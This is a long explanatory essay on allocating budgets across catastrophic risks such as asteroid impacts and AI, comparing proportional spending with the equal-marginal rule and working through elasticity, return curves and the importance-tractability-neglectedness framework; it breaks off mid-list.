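# Should spending on catastrophic risks be proportional to the estimated risk?

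## What does it mean to spend in proportion to risk?

Catastrophic risks are dangers that rarely or never materialise but would kill millions or billions of people if they did, such as an asteroid strike, an engineered pandemic, or a loss of control over advanced AI. Governments and philanthropists spend money to make such events less likely or less deadly, but people who study the subject disagree about how to divide it. Some think budgets should follow the size of the risk, so that a danger a thousand times greater gets roughly a thousand times the money. Others think money should go wherever the next dollar removes the most danger, which may not be where the danger is greatest. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, notes that US agencies routinely weigh costs against benefits for car safety and air quality but have largely not done so for catastrophic risk.

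Both camps measure a risk by its expected loss, which is the probability of a catastrophe over a stated period multiplied by the harm it would do. Richard Posner, a US federal judge whose 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* is influential in this debate, often used tsunamis to explain the idea. In *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, published by Project Syndicate, he imagined a tsunami on the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean disaster killing 250,000 people about once a century. That averages 2,500 deaths a year, even though nobody dies in most years. The period matters because, as Posner (2006) argued in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, the annual cost of protection must be compared with the annual expected loss, not with the full toll in a year when disaster strikes.

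To compare deaths with dollars, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum that government agencies assign to avoiding one expected death. In the United States it is about 10 million dollars. Economists infer it from how much money people would give up for a small reduction in risk, such as the pay cut a police officer would take for a safer beat. In a rough version that appears in Reason's *Earth Killers From Outer Space*, Posner supposes that the average American would pay 70 dollars a year to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. A hundred thousand such people would together pay 7 million dollars to avoid one expected death. In a 2003 paper described in The Harvard Crimson, the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy also found a median of 7 million dollars for prime-aged US workers.

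Scientists understand the risk from asteroids much better than the risk from AI, which makes the two useful to compare. In the surveys that advocates cite, an AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, or leaves people extinct or permanently disempowered. No such event has been recorded, so every probability comes from the judgement of experts and forecasters. An asteroid catastrophe is an impact big enough to disrupt the global climate and kill a quarter or more of the world's people. *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold* (Boslough, 2019) relays an estimate that this would take a body about 1.5 kilometres across. Astronomers can track asteroids, and planetary defence, the work of finding and deflecting asteroids and comets that could hit Earth, is an established field.

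The argument also depends heavily on the distinction between total spending, the whole budget for a risk, and marginal spending, the next dollar added to it. People easily confuse the two, and a famous legal formula is one example. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long review of Posner's book, notes that Hand left it unclear whether he meant to compare the whole cost of care with the whole expected harm, or the cost of a little more care with the harm it would prevent. The rule leads to the best level of care on the marginal reading, but only in a special case on the total reading.

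### Budgets in the ratio of the risks

Spending "in proportion to risk" can mean several things. In the plainest sense, it means dividing a budget among risks in the same ratios as their expected losses. If one risk has an expected loss of $12 billion a year and another has an expected loss of $12 million, the first would get a thousand times as much money as the second, whether the total budget is $1 billion or $10 million. This proportional rule does not determine how large the total budget should be.

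Because only the ratio counts, analysts can compare deaths directly without assigning a value to a statistical life. But they must choose between the loss expected with no spending and the remaining risk, which is the loss expected after current spending. For asteroids, this choice changes the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Boslough cites a 1994 estimate of 3,000 deaths a year as a long-run average. Surveys have since catalogued more than 90 percent of the near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre, and he now puts the assessed risk at about 100 deaths a year. Only a government that spent in proportion to remaining risk would shrink the asteroid share of its budget as the surveys succeeded.

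Some contributors to effective-altruism forums, where people debate how to do the most good with limited money, start by presuming that spending on a danger should be proportional to its probability multiplied by its harm. They hold this presumption before anyone knows what money can achieve against that danger. In the war statistics these writers use, conflicts a thousand times deadlier are far more than a thousand times rarer, so the rule allocates less money to guarding against the deadliest wars than against smaller ones.

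### Budgets near the expected loss

A stronger claim is that investment in prevention should equal the cost of the disaster times its probability. John W. Anderson attributes this "thumbnail formula" to Posner in *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, published in Resources.

Posner's asteroid example shows how this works. He considered an impact that kills 1.5 billion people and valued each life at 2 million dollars, for a loss of 3 quadrillion dollars. At a probability of 1 in 250,000 a year, the expected loss is 12 billion dollars a year. Walsh (2017), in *The Right Price for Defending Against Existential Risk of Asteroids*, a Bloomberg column carried by Insurance Journal, compared that with the 50 million dollars a year NASA then spent on its near-Earth object programme and called the budget much too low. The expected loss was 240 times the budget. When Posner wrote, NASA was spending about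 4 million dollars a year, and the expected loss was about 3,000 times that.

The 12 billion dollar figure depends heavily on its assumptions. At 9.1 million dollars per life, which Walsh gives as the US government's figure, it rises to about 55 billion. The British astronomer Martin Rees, writing in the New Statesman (2014), also multiplied probability by consequences and got a billion dollars a year, but according to Boslough he assumed a catastrophe only once every few million years. Posner also got about a billion, using a different method. He reduced the 70 dollars to 3.50 to reflect the smaller chance of dying in an impact, then multiplied by 280 million Americans.

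The probability of 1 in 250,000 comes from a British task force that reported before the surveys had done most of their work, so Walsh was comparing a budget from after the surveys with a risk from before them. Boslough's estimate of 100 deaths a year, at Posner's 2 million dollars per death, gives an expected loss of 200 million dollars a year. Compared with that, 50 million looks low by a factor of four. It may still be too little, but the shortfall is much smaller than Walsh's comparison suggests.

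Even with perfect inputs, the expected loss would set only an upper limit on worthwhile spending. If the expected loss is 12 billion dollars a year, a programme that removed the entire risk would be worth 12 billion a year, and one that removed half of it would be worth 6 billion. How far below the limit the right budget lies depends on what prevention costs, and Parson points to two extremes. If no available measure can lower the probability, the best budget is zero, however terrible the event. If a cheap measure removes the risk, the best budget is the price of that measure, which may be a tiny fraction of the expected loss.

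Posner's treatment of tsunamis fits this better than the thumbnail formula does. He thought that teaching coastal residents the warning signs, installing sirens and improving the emergency response would cost less than any reasonable estimate of the average losses. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but he expected the costs to exceed the benefits except on the most exposed or least valuable land.

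Rees and Walsh both compare spending on catastrophic risks to an insurance premium, but the comparison obscures whether the expected loss is a ceiling on spending or a target for it. In Prospect's *Rocks in space* (2001), an astronomer who had run an asteroid search in Australia put Britain's expected loss from impacts at £100 million a year, based on a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of 10 million British deaths, valued at about £1 million each. The astronomer called this the minimum that Britain should spend, since an insurer must charge at least the expected loss to survive, but found it "hard to imagine how to spend such a sum" and ended up backing a programme of about £10 million. An insurer charges the whole expected loss because it pays for the whole loss when an accident happens. A telescope budget does not compensate the victims of an impact, so telescopes are worth only the share of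 the expected loss that they help to prevent.

The ceiling on spending assumes that a gamble should be valued at its average outcome. Boslough acknowledges that some people would pay more than the probability-weighted loss when the future of the planet is at stake.

### Budgets as evidence of belief

Posner also used what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, dividing actual spending by the loss a catastrophe would cause to get the probability implied by the spending. For asteroids, $4 million divided by $3 quadrillion gives about 1 in 750 million a year, some 3,000 times lower than the astronomers' estimate of 1 in 250,000. For a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans, he divided $2 billion in annual federal research spending by a loss of $1 quadrillion and got 1 in 500,000. He thought the true probability was much higher but did not say how much.

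*What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, Reason's report on Posner's talk, objected that he had left out most of the relevant spending. Intelligence work, military operations against terrorists and ordinary medical biotechnology all lower the same risk. With those included, the article guessed that the implied probability was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. That guess requires between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year of relevant spending, which is generous. But the objection is sound, because the implied probability rises in proportion to the spending the analyst includes.

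In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, a 2025 open letter to policymakers, Lee uses this kind of inference to make a demand. Lee compares about 800 billion dollars of US military spending with about 0.1 billion for AI safety. Lee argues that a government that spends 8,000 times less on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) must believe that AI risk is 8,000 times smaller. Lee assumes the military risk to a powerful country is at most an 8 percent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. Dividing by 8,000 gives at most a 0.001 percent chance for AI.

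In the surveys that Lee cites, the median AI expert put the risk at 5 to 12 percent, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, put it at 2.1 percent. Lee argues that an official can hold an estimate as low as 0.001 percent only if she is about 99.95 percent sure that the experts are wrong. If she sees even a 0.05 percent chance that further study would persuade her that the risk is 2 percent, that possibility alone adds 0.001 percent to her estimate.

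The budget ratio is crude, since Lee divides an American military budget by a worldwide estimate of AI safety funding. This works against Lee's own case, because an American figure for AI safety would be smaller and the ratio larger. The argument depends mainly on an assumption in a footnote that extra money reduces both risks similarly. This rules out a case in which 10 percent more military spending cuts military risk by 10 percent while 10 percent more AI spending cuts AI risk by only 0.1 percent. In economists' terms, Lee assumes that the two risks have a similar elasticity, which is the percentage by which remaining risk falls when spending on it rises by one percent. Lee argues that uncertainty about this assumption does little damage to the argument. Given an even chance that 10 percent more money cuts AI risk by 10 percent, the expected cut is at least 5 percent, and an error of a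 factor of two matters little when the dispute is over a factor of thousands.

One commenter replied that even a reader who accepts the median estimates has to weight them by "the marginal change that spending makes". The commenter doubted that more AI spending would increase safety at all and thought it might just speed AI up. Another called the opening claim a non sequitur, because the right ratio of spending on two causes need not match the ratio of the risks. Lee answered that a gap of thousands still needs an explanation, and that the only possible one is near-certainty that no countermeasure can reduce AI risk.

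The commenters are right that a budget ratio implies no belief about risk without a further belief about what the money buys. Lee has a point about the size of the explanation required, but the letter contains no evidence for the asserted even chance of success.

Budgets reflect how much people care about a risk as well as how likely they think it is. Boslough recalls a calculation from the early 1990s that antibiotics at 25 cents a treatment could have prevented most of the world's 3.6 million annual deaths from pneumonia. The money did not appear, though nobody doubted the probability of pneumonia. Bailey, a columnist, likewise reads the few millions spent on asteroids as a sign of how much people care. He treats the spending as support for the economist William Nordhaus, who denies that societies will pay unlimited sums to escape minute risks. Posner had seen the same spending as a mistake.

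### The rival rule

Under the equal-marginal rule, a planner divides money so that the last dollar spent on each risk reduces expected loss by the same amount. Suppose the last million dollars spent on telescopes prevents one expected death, and the last million spent on AI safety research prevents two. The planner should then move money from telescopes to AI research until the two figures are equal. If the last million spent on telescopes prevented more deaths, the planner should move money the other way, even if AI were the far larger danger.

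The size of a risk still matters under the equal-marginal rule, since removing one percent of a large risk saves more lives than removing one percent of a small one, but it matters only in combination with the cost of removing that one percent. If spending one percent more on a risk cuts it by the same percentage for every risk, the equal-marginal and proportional rules produce identical budgets. Lee's footnote describes roughly that case.

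## When is proportional spending the best way to divide a budget?

Proportional spending is the best way to divide a budget when every risk has the same elasticity and "risk" means remaining risk. The derivation is short, and it also gives the best division when elasticities differ.

### From the last dollar to a formula

Suppose a planner has a fixed budget to divide among several risks. For each risk, let x be the money spent on it and r(x) the remaining risk. The planner wants to minimize the sum of the remaining risks. Assume for now that the risks add up, that money spent on one has no effect on another, and that spending on each risk has diminishing returns.

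The amount by which one more dollar lowers a risk is the slope of its curve, −r′(x), with a minus sign because r falls as x rises. Under the equal-marginal rule, the planner moves money from risks with shallow slopes to risks with steep ones until the slopes are equal. Every risk that gets money then satisfies

−r′(x) = λ

where λ is the same number for all of them, and measures what the last dollar of the budget achieves.

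In these symbols, the elasticity is e = −r′(x) · x ÷ r(x), so the slope equals e · r(x) ÷ x. Setting the slope equal to λ gives

x = e · r(x) ÷ λ

Spending on each risk should therefore be proportional to its elasticity multiplied by its remaining risk. The size of the budget determines λ, because the amounts have to add up to the total. At the best division, a risk with an elasticity of 0.1 and a remaining risk of 60 gets as much money as one with an elasticity of 0.3 and a remaining risk of 20. If the two elasticities were equal, spending would be proportional to remaining risk alone, and the first would get three times as much as the second.

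The same algebra gives a test for underfunding. The return on the next dollar is the elasticity multiplied by risk per dollar (remaining risk divided by current spending). An analyst who compares only risk per dollar assumes that the elasticities are equal.

The equal-slope condition is standard. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, treats it as "the textbook benchmark" for dividing a limited budget. Gaylor and Chen (1997) derived it for mixtures of toxic substances in *Strategy for Cost-Effective Reduction of the Sum of Health Risk Estimates*. They found that the same condition holds if the planner instead sets a target for total risk and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked how large the budget for a single risk should be and arrived at the same product of elasticity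 and remaining risk, multiplied by the value of a life.

Marketers use a version of the formula for advertising, with sales in place of remaining risk. KLU's *A Smarter Way to Allocate Your Advertising Budget* warns against the opposite of the proportional rule's mistake, which is to consider elasticity and ignore size. For example, a logistics company should not spend heavily on advertising rail freight just because rail customers respond strongly, if few of its shipments go by rail. Fischer, Albers and colleagues (2014) estimated that a model of this general kind, which weighed marketing effectiveness against profit contribution and growth potential, could raise profits at the drug and chemicals company Bayer by more than 50 percent. This suggests that ordinary budgeting can be far from the best division even when a company has good data on the effects of its spending.

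Hammitt applied the same logic to environmental policy in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*. He argued that ranking dangers by size is neither necessary nor sufficient for allocating money well. In his example, dangers A, B and C run from largest to smallest, but at current spending an extra dollar reduces C the most and B the least, so extra money should go to C first, then A, then B. He thought that ranking by size could still be a useful shortcut if the largest risks also fall fastest as spending rises, which tends to happen when reducing people's exposure costs about the same for different dangers. The shortcut is attractive because the full calculation requires far more information, including how well each measure works, what it costs, and what new risks it creates.

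In an example with invented numbers from Gaylor and Chen, the formula works and the proportional rule partly works. A regulator has $10 million to reduce the risks from three substances, which are 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000. Halving the smallest risk costs $1 million, halving the middle one costs $9 million and halving the largest costs $3 million. Spending the same amount again halves the risk again. The best division puts $2.27 million into the smallest risk, $0.90 million into the middle one and $6.82 million into the largest. The smallest and largest risks receive money in proportion to their size, but the middle one makes up a third of the total risk and gets 9 percent of the money.

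At that division, spending one percent more on each risk would cut the smallest and the largest by about 1.6 percent, but the middle one by only 0.07 percent. The smallest and largest have equal elasticities because the largest is three times the size and costs three times as much to halve. The proportional rule therefore divides money correctly between those two, giving the largest three times as much. It fails for the middle risk, which is twice the size of the smallest but costs nine times as much to halve. Gaylor and Chen also pointed out that regulators often aim to bring every risk down to the same level, such as one in a million, and that this is the best policy only if all the risks fall at the same rate per dollar.

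### Five shapes of return

The shape of the curve r(x) determines how the best budget depends on the original size of a risk. Suppose two risks respond to money in the same way but have expected losses of 100 and 1, and the budget is 101 in the same units. The proportional rule gives 100 to the large risk and 1 to the small one.

| Shape of returns | Remaining risk, for an expected loss of E | Best split | Total risk left at best split | Total risk left at 100 and 1 |
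|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | E × (1 − 0.1 × ln x) | 100 and 1 | 54.95 | 54.95 |
| Inverse | E ÷ x | 91.8 and 9.2 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Square-root benefits | E × (1 − 0.05 × √x) | 100.99 and 0.01 | 50.75 | 50.95 |
| Exponential | E × e^(−0.05x) | 96.6 and 4.4 | 1.60 | 1.63 |
| Constant | E × (1 − 0.005x) | 101 and 0 | 50.50 | 51.00 |

For logarithmic and inverse returns, E is the loss when spending is 1, because both formulas break down as spending approaches zero. In the exponential formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not the elasticity.

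Most of the differences come from how quickly the value of the next dollar falls as spending rises. At equal spending, a dollar does 100 times as much good against the large risk as against the small one. With logarithmic returns, doubling the spending on a risk halves the value of the next dollar, so the planner has to spend 100 times as much on the large risk before the next dollar does equal good against both. With inverse returns, each doubling cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter, so a tenfold difference in spending is enough. With square-root benefits, each doubling cuts it by only about 30 percent, so the large risk needs 10,000 times the money. In general, if the value of the next dollar falls as 1 ÷ xˢ, the best budgets are proportional to the expected losses raised to the power 1/s. They are proportional to the expected losses themselves only when s is 1, the logarithmic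 case.

Cotton-Barratt, in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that fields with many unlike problems, such as scientific research, tend towards logarithmic returns over a reasonable range. If he is right, that supports spending in proportion to the original losses, whereas equal elasticities support spending in proportion to the remaining risks. With logarithmic returns, the large risk gets 100 times the money, in line with the original losses, although the remaining risks are about 54 and 1. With inverse returns, every elasticity is exactly 1, and the large risk gets ten times the money, in line with the remaining risks of 1.09 and 0.11. Both rules hold at once if the cost of removing a given percentage of a risk rises in proportion to the size of the risk, as it does for the smallest and largest of Gaylor and Chen's substances.

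*Vulnerabilities to Terrorism* (Brunet 2006), a draft paper on American homeland-security grants, uses a slightly different version of inverse returns. It divides the expected damage to each target by 1 + kx, where x is the target's funding and k measures how effective the money is. Because of the added 1, a target with no funding suffers its original expected damage rather than an infinite amount. With k equal to 1, the best split of the 101 becomes 92.6 and 8.4. Targets with a low enough expected damage, or a low enough k, get nothing.

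Brunet expected a target's funding to rise with the effectiveness of the money, k, but the formula implies this only until spending has removed half of the damage. Suppose a target has an expected damage of 100, and the last dollar spent elsewhere removes one unit of damage. The target should get nothing if k is 0.01, 25 if k is 0.04, and only 9 if k is 1. When a measure is very effective, a little money removes most of the damage, and further money does more good elsewhere. A target can therefore have a small budget either because its risk is too hard to reduce or because it is easy to reduce.

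Exponential returns have long been used in search theory, where the problem is to spread effort over an area to maximize the chance of finding an object. According to de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, earlier work had solved that problem by assuming that the chance of detection follows an exponential curve, which he considered fairly realistic for many military uses but not for others. In the example here, each dollar removes about 5 percent of the remaining risk. The planner spends only on the large risk until its remaining loss has fallen from 100 to 1, which takes about 92 of the budget, and then splits the rest evenly between the two. At the best split, both remaining risks are 0.80, although one began 100 times larger than the other. The small risk would get no money if its expected loss were below about 0.64.

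*On the Expected Maximum Deficit and the Optimal Allocation of Reserves* (2026) has a similar result, called water-filling, for dividing a reserve fund among several business units. Water poured into a basin with an uneven floor fills the deepest parts first and rises to a common level, leaving any higher parts of the floor dry. Likewise, a planner with exponential returns spends on the worst risks first and may spend nothing on the mildest ones.

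Jones also uses an exponential curve, but in his model spending cannot remove part of the risk, which he sets at half in his baseline. This part adds to the remaining risk and lowers the elasticity. A planner who looked only at the remaining risk would allocate money to risk that spending cannot reduce.

With constant returns, each dollar does as much as the one before it, so the planner should put everything into the best buy until nothing is left to gain there. In the example, that is the large risk, because a dollar removes the same percentage of either risk. The small risk would come first if it were more than 100 times easier to reduce in percentage terms. *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) works through a case with five projects and a budget of 70. The two projects with the highest benefit per dollar cost 10 and 40, and both get full funding.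 The next best costs 30, so the remaining 20 pays for two-thirds of it, and the other two get nothing. The partly funded project's benefit-cost ratio, 2.0, is the cutoff for the others. Health services use a similar rule when they approve treatments whose cost per unit of health falls below a threshold. *Health care resource allocation*, a review of such rules, notes that the method is efficient if the threshold is well calibrated and every programme can run at full or partial scale with constant returns.

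In the last two columns of the table, the proportional rule leaves much more risk than the best split only in the inverse case. In the other cases the difference is small or zero, because both risks respond to money in the same way and the large one should get nearly everything under any of these shapes. The rule does much worse if the large risk is also much harder to reduce. Suppose returns are exponential, but a dollar removes 0.005 percent of the large risk and about 5 percent of the small one, a thousandfold difference. The best split is then about 55 for the large risk and 46 for the small one, which removes 1.17 units of expected loss, while the proportional split of 100 and 1 removes only 0.55. If the difference were exactly a hundredfold, 100 and 1 would be the best split again, because a given percentage cut would cost 100 times as much for the risk that is 100 times as large.

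In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) ran simulations to test formulas that many organisations use to set priorities, such as probability multiplied by impact. Choices based on these formulas sometimes achieved as little as 60 percent of the risk reduction possible for the same cost. Choices based on risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100 percent for all but the smallest budgets. Cox chose conditions to favour the simple formulas, with independent risks and evenly spread values. Catastrophic risks can differ by factors of thousands, so the loss from ignoring costs could be larger than in his simulations.

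### Risks that need a lump sum

The derivation assumed that each dollar achieves less than the one before. This is false for a measure with a fixed cost, because half the price of a telescope buys nothing that can find an asteroid, and the first million spent on a vaccine may produce no vaccine. In such cases the right budget is zero until the risk reaches a certain size, then jumps to the full cost of the measure.

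Suppose that the only way to reduce the small risk in the example is a telescope that costs 10 and removes 90 percent of it, while the large risk has exponential returns as before. If the planner puts all 101 into the large risk, the large risk falls to 0.64 and the small one stays at 1, a total of 1.64. If the planner buys the telescope and spends the other 91 on the large risk, the large risk falls to 1.06 and the small one to 0.10, a total of 1.16. The telescope would be worth buying at any price up to about 17.5, and above that the planner should spend nothing on the small risk.

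The best amount to spend also changes abruptly with the size of the risk. If a telescope costs 10, the best amount is zero when the expected loss is below about 0.46 and exactly 10 when the loss is higher, however large it is. The proportional rule gives the small risk 1, which is too little to buy the telescope.

Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, studied a gentler version of this problem, in which the value of the next dollar first rises and then falls. In their vaccination example, the first few doses do little for anyone but the recipients, because the disease can still spread among everyone else. Once a large share of the population is immune, outbreaks die out and each further dose adds little. They argue that research and development often has the same S-shaped curve, since 100,000 dollars has almost no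 chance of producing a sophisticated invention.

When the total budget is small enough, the planner should give all of it to one project, even if another project is identical. In one example, two identical projects compete for a budget of 0.6. Giving it all to one yields an expected benefit of about 0.53, compared with about 0.17 for an even split. The even split is the worst possible division even though it satisfies the equal-slope condition, because that condition identifies the best division only where returns diminish.

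The best amount to spend on a project can also fall as the total budget grows. In the same example, one project should get all the money until the budget reaches 1. As the budget grows from 1 to 1.225, that project's funding should fall from 1 to about 0.61 while the other project catches up. After that, they should share the budget equally.

*Designing Independent Variation* does not recommend its own textbook benchmark for practical use, because the costs it later considers violate the benchmark's assumptions. The same caution applies to any small budget that has to pay for a few large items. Fixed costs matter less when a budget is large compared with each item, because the planner can buy many whole telescopes and vaccines and have only a small share of the money left over.

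### Today's risk and the original risk

Most published estimates of a danger are estimates of the risk that remains under current controls. Hammitt notes that when agencies rank environmental dangers, they have mostly compared these "residual risks". The formula also uses remaining risk, but multiplies it by elasticity. If an official leaves out elasticity and funds each programme in proportion to today's risk, a programme that has reduced its risk loses money as a result.

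In the exponential example, suppose the money buys protection that lasts only a year, such as inspections or guards. At the best split of 96.6 and 4.4, both remaining risks are 0.80. An official who sees two equal risks and follows the proportional rule will give each of them 50.5, and the total remaining risk will rise from 1.6 to 8.1. The next year's estimates are 8.0 for the large risk and 0.08 for the small one, so the official gives them 100 and 1. That brings the large risk below the small one, so the following year's split is about 42 and 59, and the budget never settles.

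An official who divides the budget in proportion to each remaining risk times its elasticity avoids this problem. At the best split, the two remaining risks are equal but their elasticities are about 4.8 and 0.22, which justifies very unequal budgets, and the split doesn't change. Starting from an even split, the same method gives 100 and 1 the next year, 99.6 and 1.4 the year after, and then gradually approaches 96.6 and 4.4. It takes several rounds because the elasticities and remaining risks change as the money moves.

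Looking only at a programme's past record causes the opposite error. Averaged over its whole budget, the large risk's programme removed about 1.03 units of expected loss per dollar, and the small risk's programme removed about 0.045. But the last dollar spent on each removed the same amount, about 0.04, so moving money to the programme with the better average would increase the total risk. Špačková and Straub found a related problem in risk protection engineering, where analysts often define benefit-cost ratios inconsistently and so fail to choose the best measures, particularly when a limited budget must cover several systems.

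Asteroid surveys have had this kind of success. Boslough's figures are 3,000 deaths a year before the surveys and about 100 after, so a government that funded planetary defence in proportion to today's risk would cut the budget by about 97 percent. Whether that cut would be harmful depends on how long the protection lasts. Astronomers do not have to rediscover the same asteroids every year, so much of the gain would survive even if the surveys closed. The part that depends on continued work, such as updating orbits and watching for uncatalogued objects, would gradually be lost.

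The original figure of 3,000 is no better as a guide to spending on the next telescope, because the catalogue has already removed most of that risk. To set the budget, a planner needs to know how much risk would return if the current work stopped and how much more the work would remove if it expanded. The estimates of total risk from before and after the surveys don't measure either amount.

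## How much can tractability and neglectedness differ between risks?

The best budget for a risk depends on its elasticity as well as its size, but nobody has measured the elasticity of most catastrophic risks. If elasticities differ by a factor of two or three, planners lose little by ignoring them and spending in proportion to remaining risk, but if they differ by a factor of thousands, the size of a risk is a poor guide to its budget. People who compare causes as different as malaria and nuclear war have argued for years about how large the differences can be, mostly using a framework with three factors.

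### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving created the framework, and researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute helped quantify it. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the version with exact units. The table's example is an invented risk that kills an average of 10,000 people a year and receives $100 million a year. Increasing that funding by one percent would reduce the risk by 0.1 percent.

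| Factor | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Good done per percent of the problem solved | 100 deaths avoided per percent |
| Tractability | Percent of the problem solved per percent increase in spending | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness | Percent increase in spending per extra dollar | 1 percent per $1 million |
| All three multiplied | Good done per extra dollar | 10 deaths avoided per $1 million |

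Multiplying the factors cancels the percentages and leaves good done per dollar. This is true by definition, whatever the shape of returns. If "the problem" means the remaining risk, tractability is elasticity, and the product is elasticity times risk per dollar, as in the allocation formula.

80,000 Hours measures tractability as the share of the remaining problem that doubling effort would solve, because a doubling is easier to imagine than a one percent increase. The two measures can give different results. In the earlier example with exponential returns, the elasticities at the best split were about 4.8 and 0.22, a 22-fold difference. Doubling spending would remove 99 percent of one remaining risk and 20 percent of the other, only a fivefold difference, because spending cannot remove more than 100 percent of a risk.

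80,000 Hours scores problems on importance, neglectedness and tractability, with two extra points meaning ten times as much. The scales span a factor of 100 million for importance, one million for neglectedness and 10,000 for tractability. As an example of neglectedness, 80,000 Hours contrasts about $300 billion a year for global health with less than $100 million for tackling factory farming. By total score, some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but 80,000 Hours doubts that the true differences are so large. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least four points, a factor of 100.

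### Risk per dollar as a test

Importance multiplied by neglectedness is risk per dollar, which an analyst can calculate from an estimate of the risk and a budget. Tractability has to be estimated separately. If one danger kills an expected 50,000 people a year and receives $50 million, and another kills 1,000 and receives $1 billion, risk per dollar is 1,000 times higher for the first. If the two are equally tractable, the next dollar does 1,000 times as much good when spent on the first. If the first is 100 times less tractable, the next dollar still does ten times as much good there. If it is 10,000 times less tractable, money should move from the first to the second.

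The test therefore works when the gap in risk per dollar is larger than any plausible gap in tractability. If planners already followed the equal-marginal rule, the two gaps would always be the same size, because risk per dollar would be high exactly where elasticity was low. High risk per dollar is evidence of underfunding only if there is some reason to think the existing division of money is wrong.

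80,000 Hours similarly warns that neglect is a good sign only if other people neglect a problem for bad reasons. It thinks they often do, because society is far from efficient at doing good. One such reason is a difference in values. Someone who cares about a goal ten times as much as the average person should expect about ten times as much impact, by her own standards, from working on it. On this view, anyone who gives future generations more weight than governments do will find the risk of human extinction underfunded, even if governments spend sensibly by their own standards.

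### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns requires no data on the specific problem. He considers one-off problems whose difficulty is unknown even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving the Goldbach conjecture, a claim about prime numbers. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but it isn't such a problem because people can estimate its cost.

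He assumes that each problem has a threshold D. Spending D solves the problem completely, and spending less achieves nothing. Because D is unknown, more money buys a greater chance of reaching it. His rough standard for deep uncertainty is that no tenfold range of costs contains D with a probability above 30 percent. He approximates such beliefs by assuming that D is equally likely to fall in any doubling between x, the lowest plausible cost, and y, the highest. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

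ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

Suppose solving a problem takes D dollars, where D is between $1 million and $10 billion and is equally likely to fall in any doubling within that range. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million then adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does raising it from $1 billion to $2 billion. If x and y are the lower and upper limits on D and z is current spending, the next dollar adds 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x)) to the chance of success, so returns are logarithmic.

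These are the chances before work begins. If spending $100 million has not solved the problem, D must be higher than that, and the chance that the next doubling will succeed rises to 15 percent. After $1 billion without success, it is 30 percent. Fallenstein and Mennen suggested a different curve, a Pareto distribution, for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. Under their curve, the chance of success from the next dollar is also inversely proportional to the money already spent, but the curve assumes that the problem can definitely be solved.

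The formula also suggests that tractability varies little between problems of this kind. Each doubling of spending adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success if the plausible costs span two orders of magnitude, and 3.8 points if they span eight. For a doubling to add only one point, the plausible costs would have to span 30 orders of magnitude.

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (Moorhouse, 2024) uses the same model to explain why people overestimate the chance that extra spending will finish solving a problem. Suppose the rest of the world will spend $100 million on a problem, and an advocate's best guess is that solving it takes $150 million. If that guess were certain to be right, another $100 million would raise the chance of success from zero to 100%. If the true cost could be anywhere between $1 million and $10 billion, the extra money adds only 7.5 percentage points.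 Moorhouse thinks few people make this mistake explicitly, but that some overestimate the chance that their own effort will be decisive, particularly on hard problems in AI.

Cotton-Barratt notes that the pattern breaks when people know something about a project's minimum or maximum cost. If a project includes a routine task that costs 1,000 units, the early doublings of spending give no chance of success. If a slow method is sure to work at a cost of 100,000, the chance of success jumps when spending reaches that amount. Many measures against disasters include a routine task, such as manufacturing vaccine doses or building a telescope.

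### From single problems to whole fields

A budget for a risk usually pays for many projects. Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to a field of many problems by assuming that their difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million. Solving the first ten costs $10 million, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion, so each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same number of additional solutions.

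The result does not depend much on how well researchers choose their problems. Returns are roughly logarithmic if they take the best-value problems first or the easiest first, and diminish a little more slowly if they work on everything at once. Cotton-Barratt modelled the last case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. When spending rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He suspects that the departure from logarithmic returns is an artefact, because the number of open questions in his model shrinks with progress, while in real fields it usually grows.

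The argument fails for a field in which one discovery is worth far more than all the others, because returns jump when somebody makes it. It also fails near the beginning and the end of a field, where the supply of easy or hard problems runs out.

### Evidence for logarithmic returns

If returns are logarithmic and spending grows exponentially, results should arrive at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt looks for this pattern in several places:

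- **Science.** In *Scientific Progress* (1978), Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries grew in a straight line over time while resources grew exponentially, and he inferred logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt found Rescher's work only after his own model had led him to the same prediction.
- **Drugs.** The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line, although spending on research has grown exponentially.
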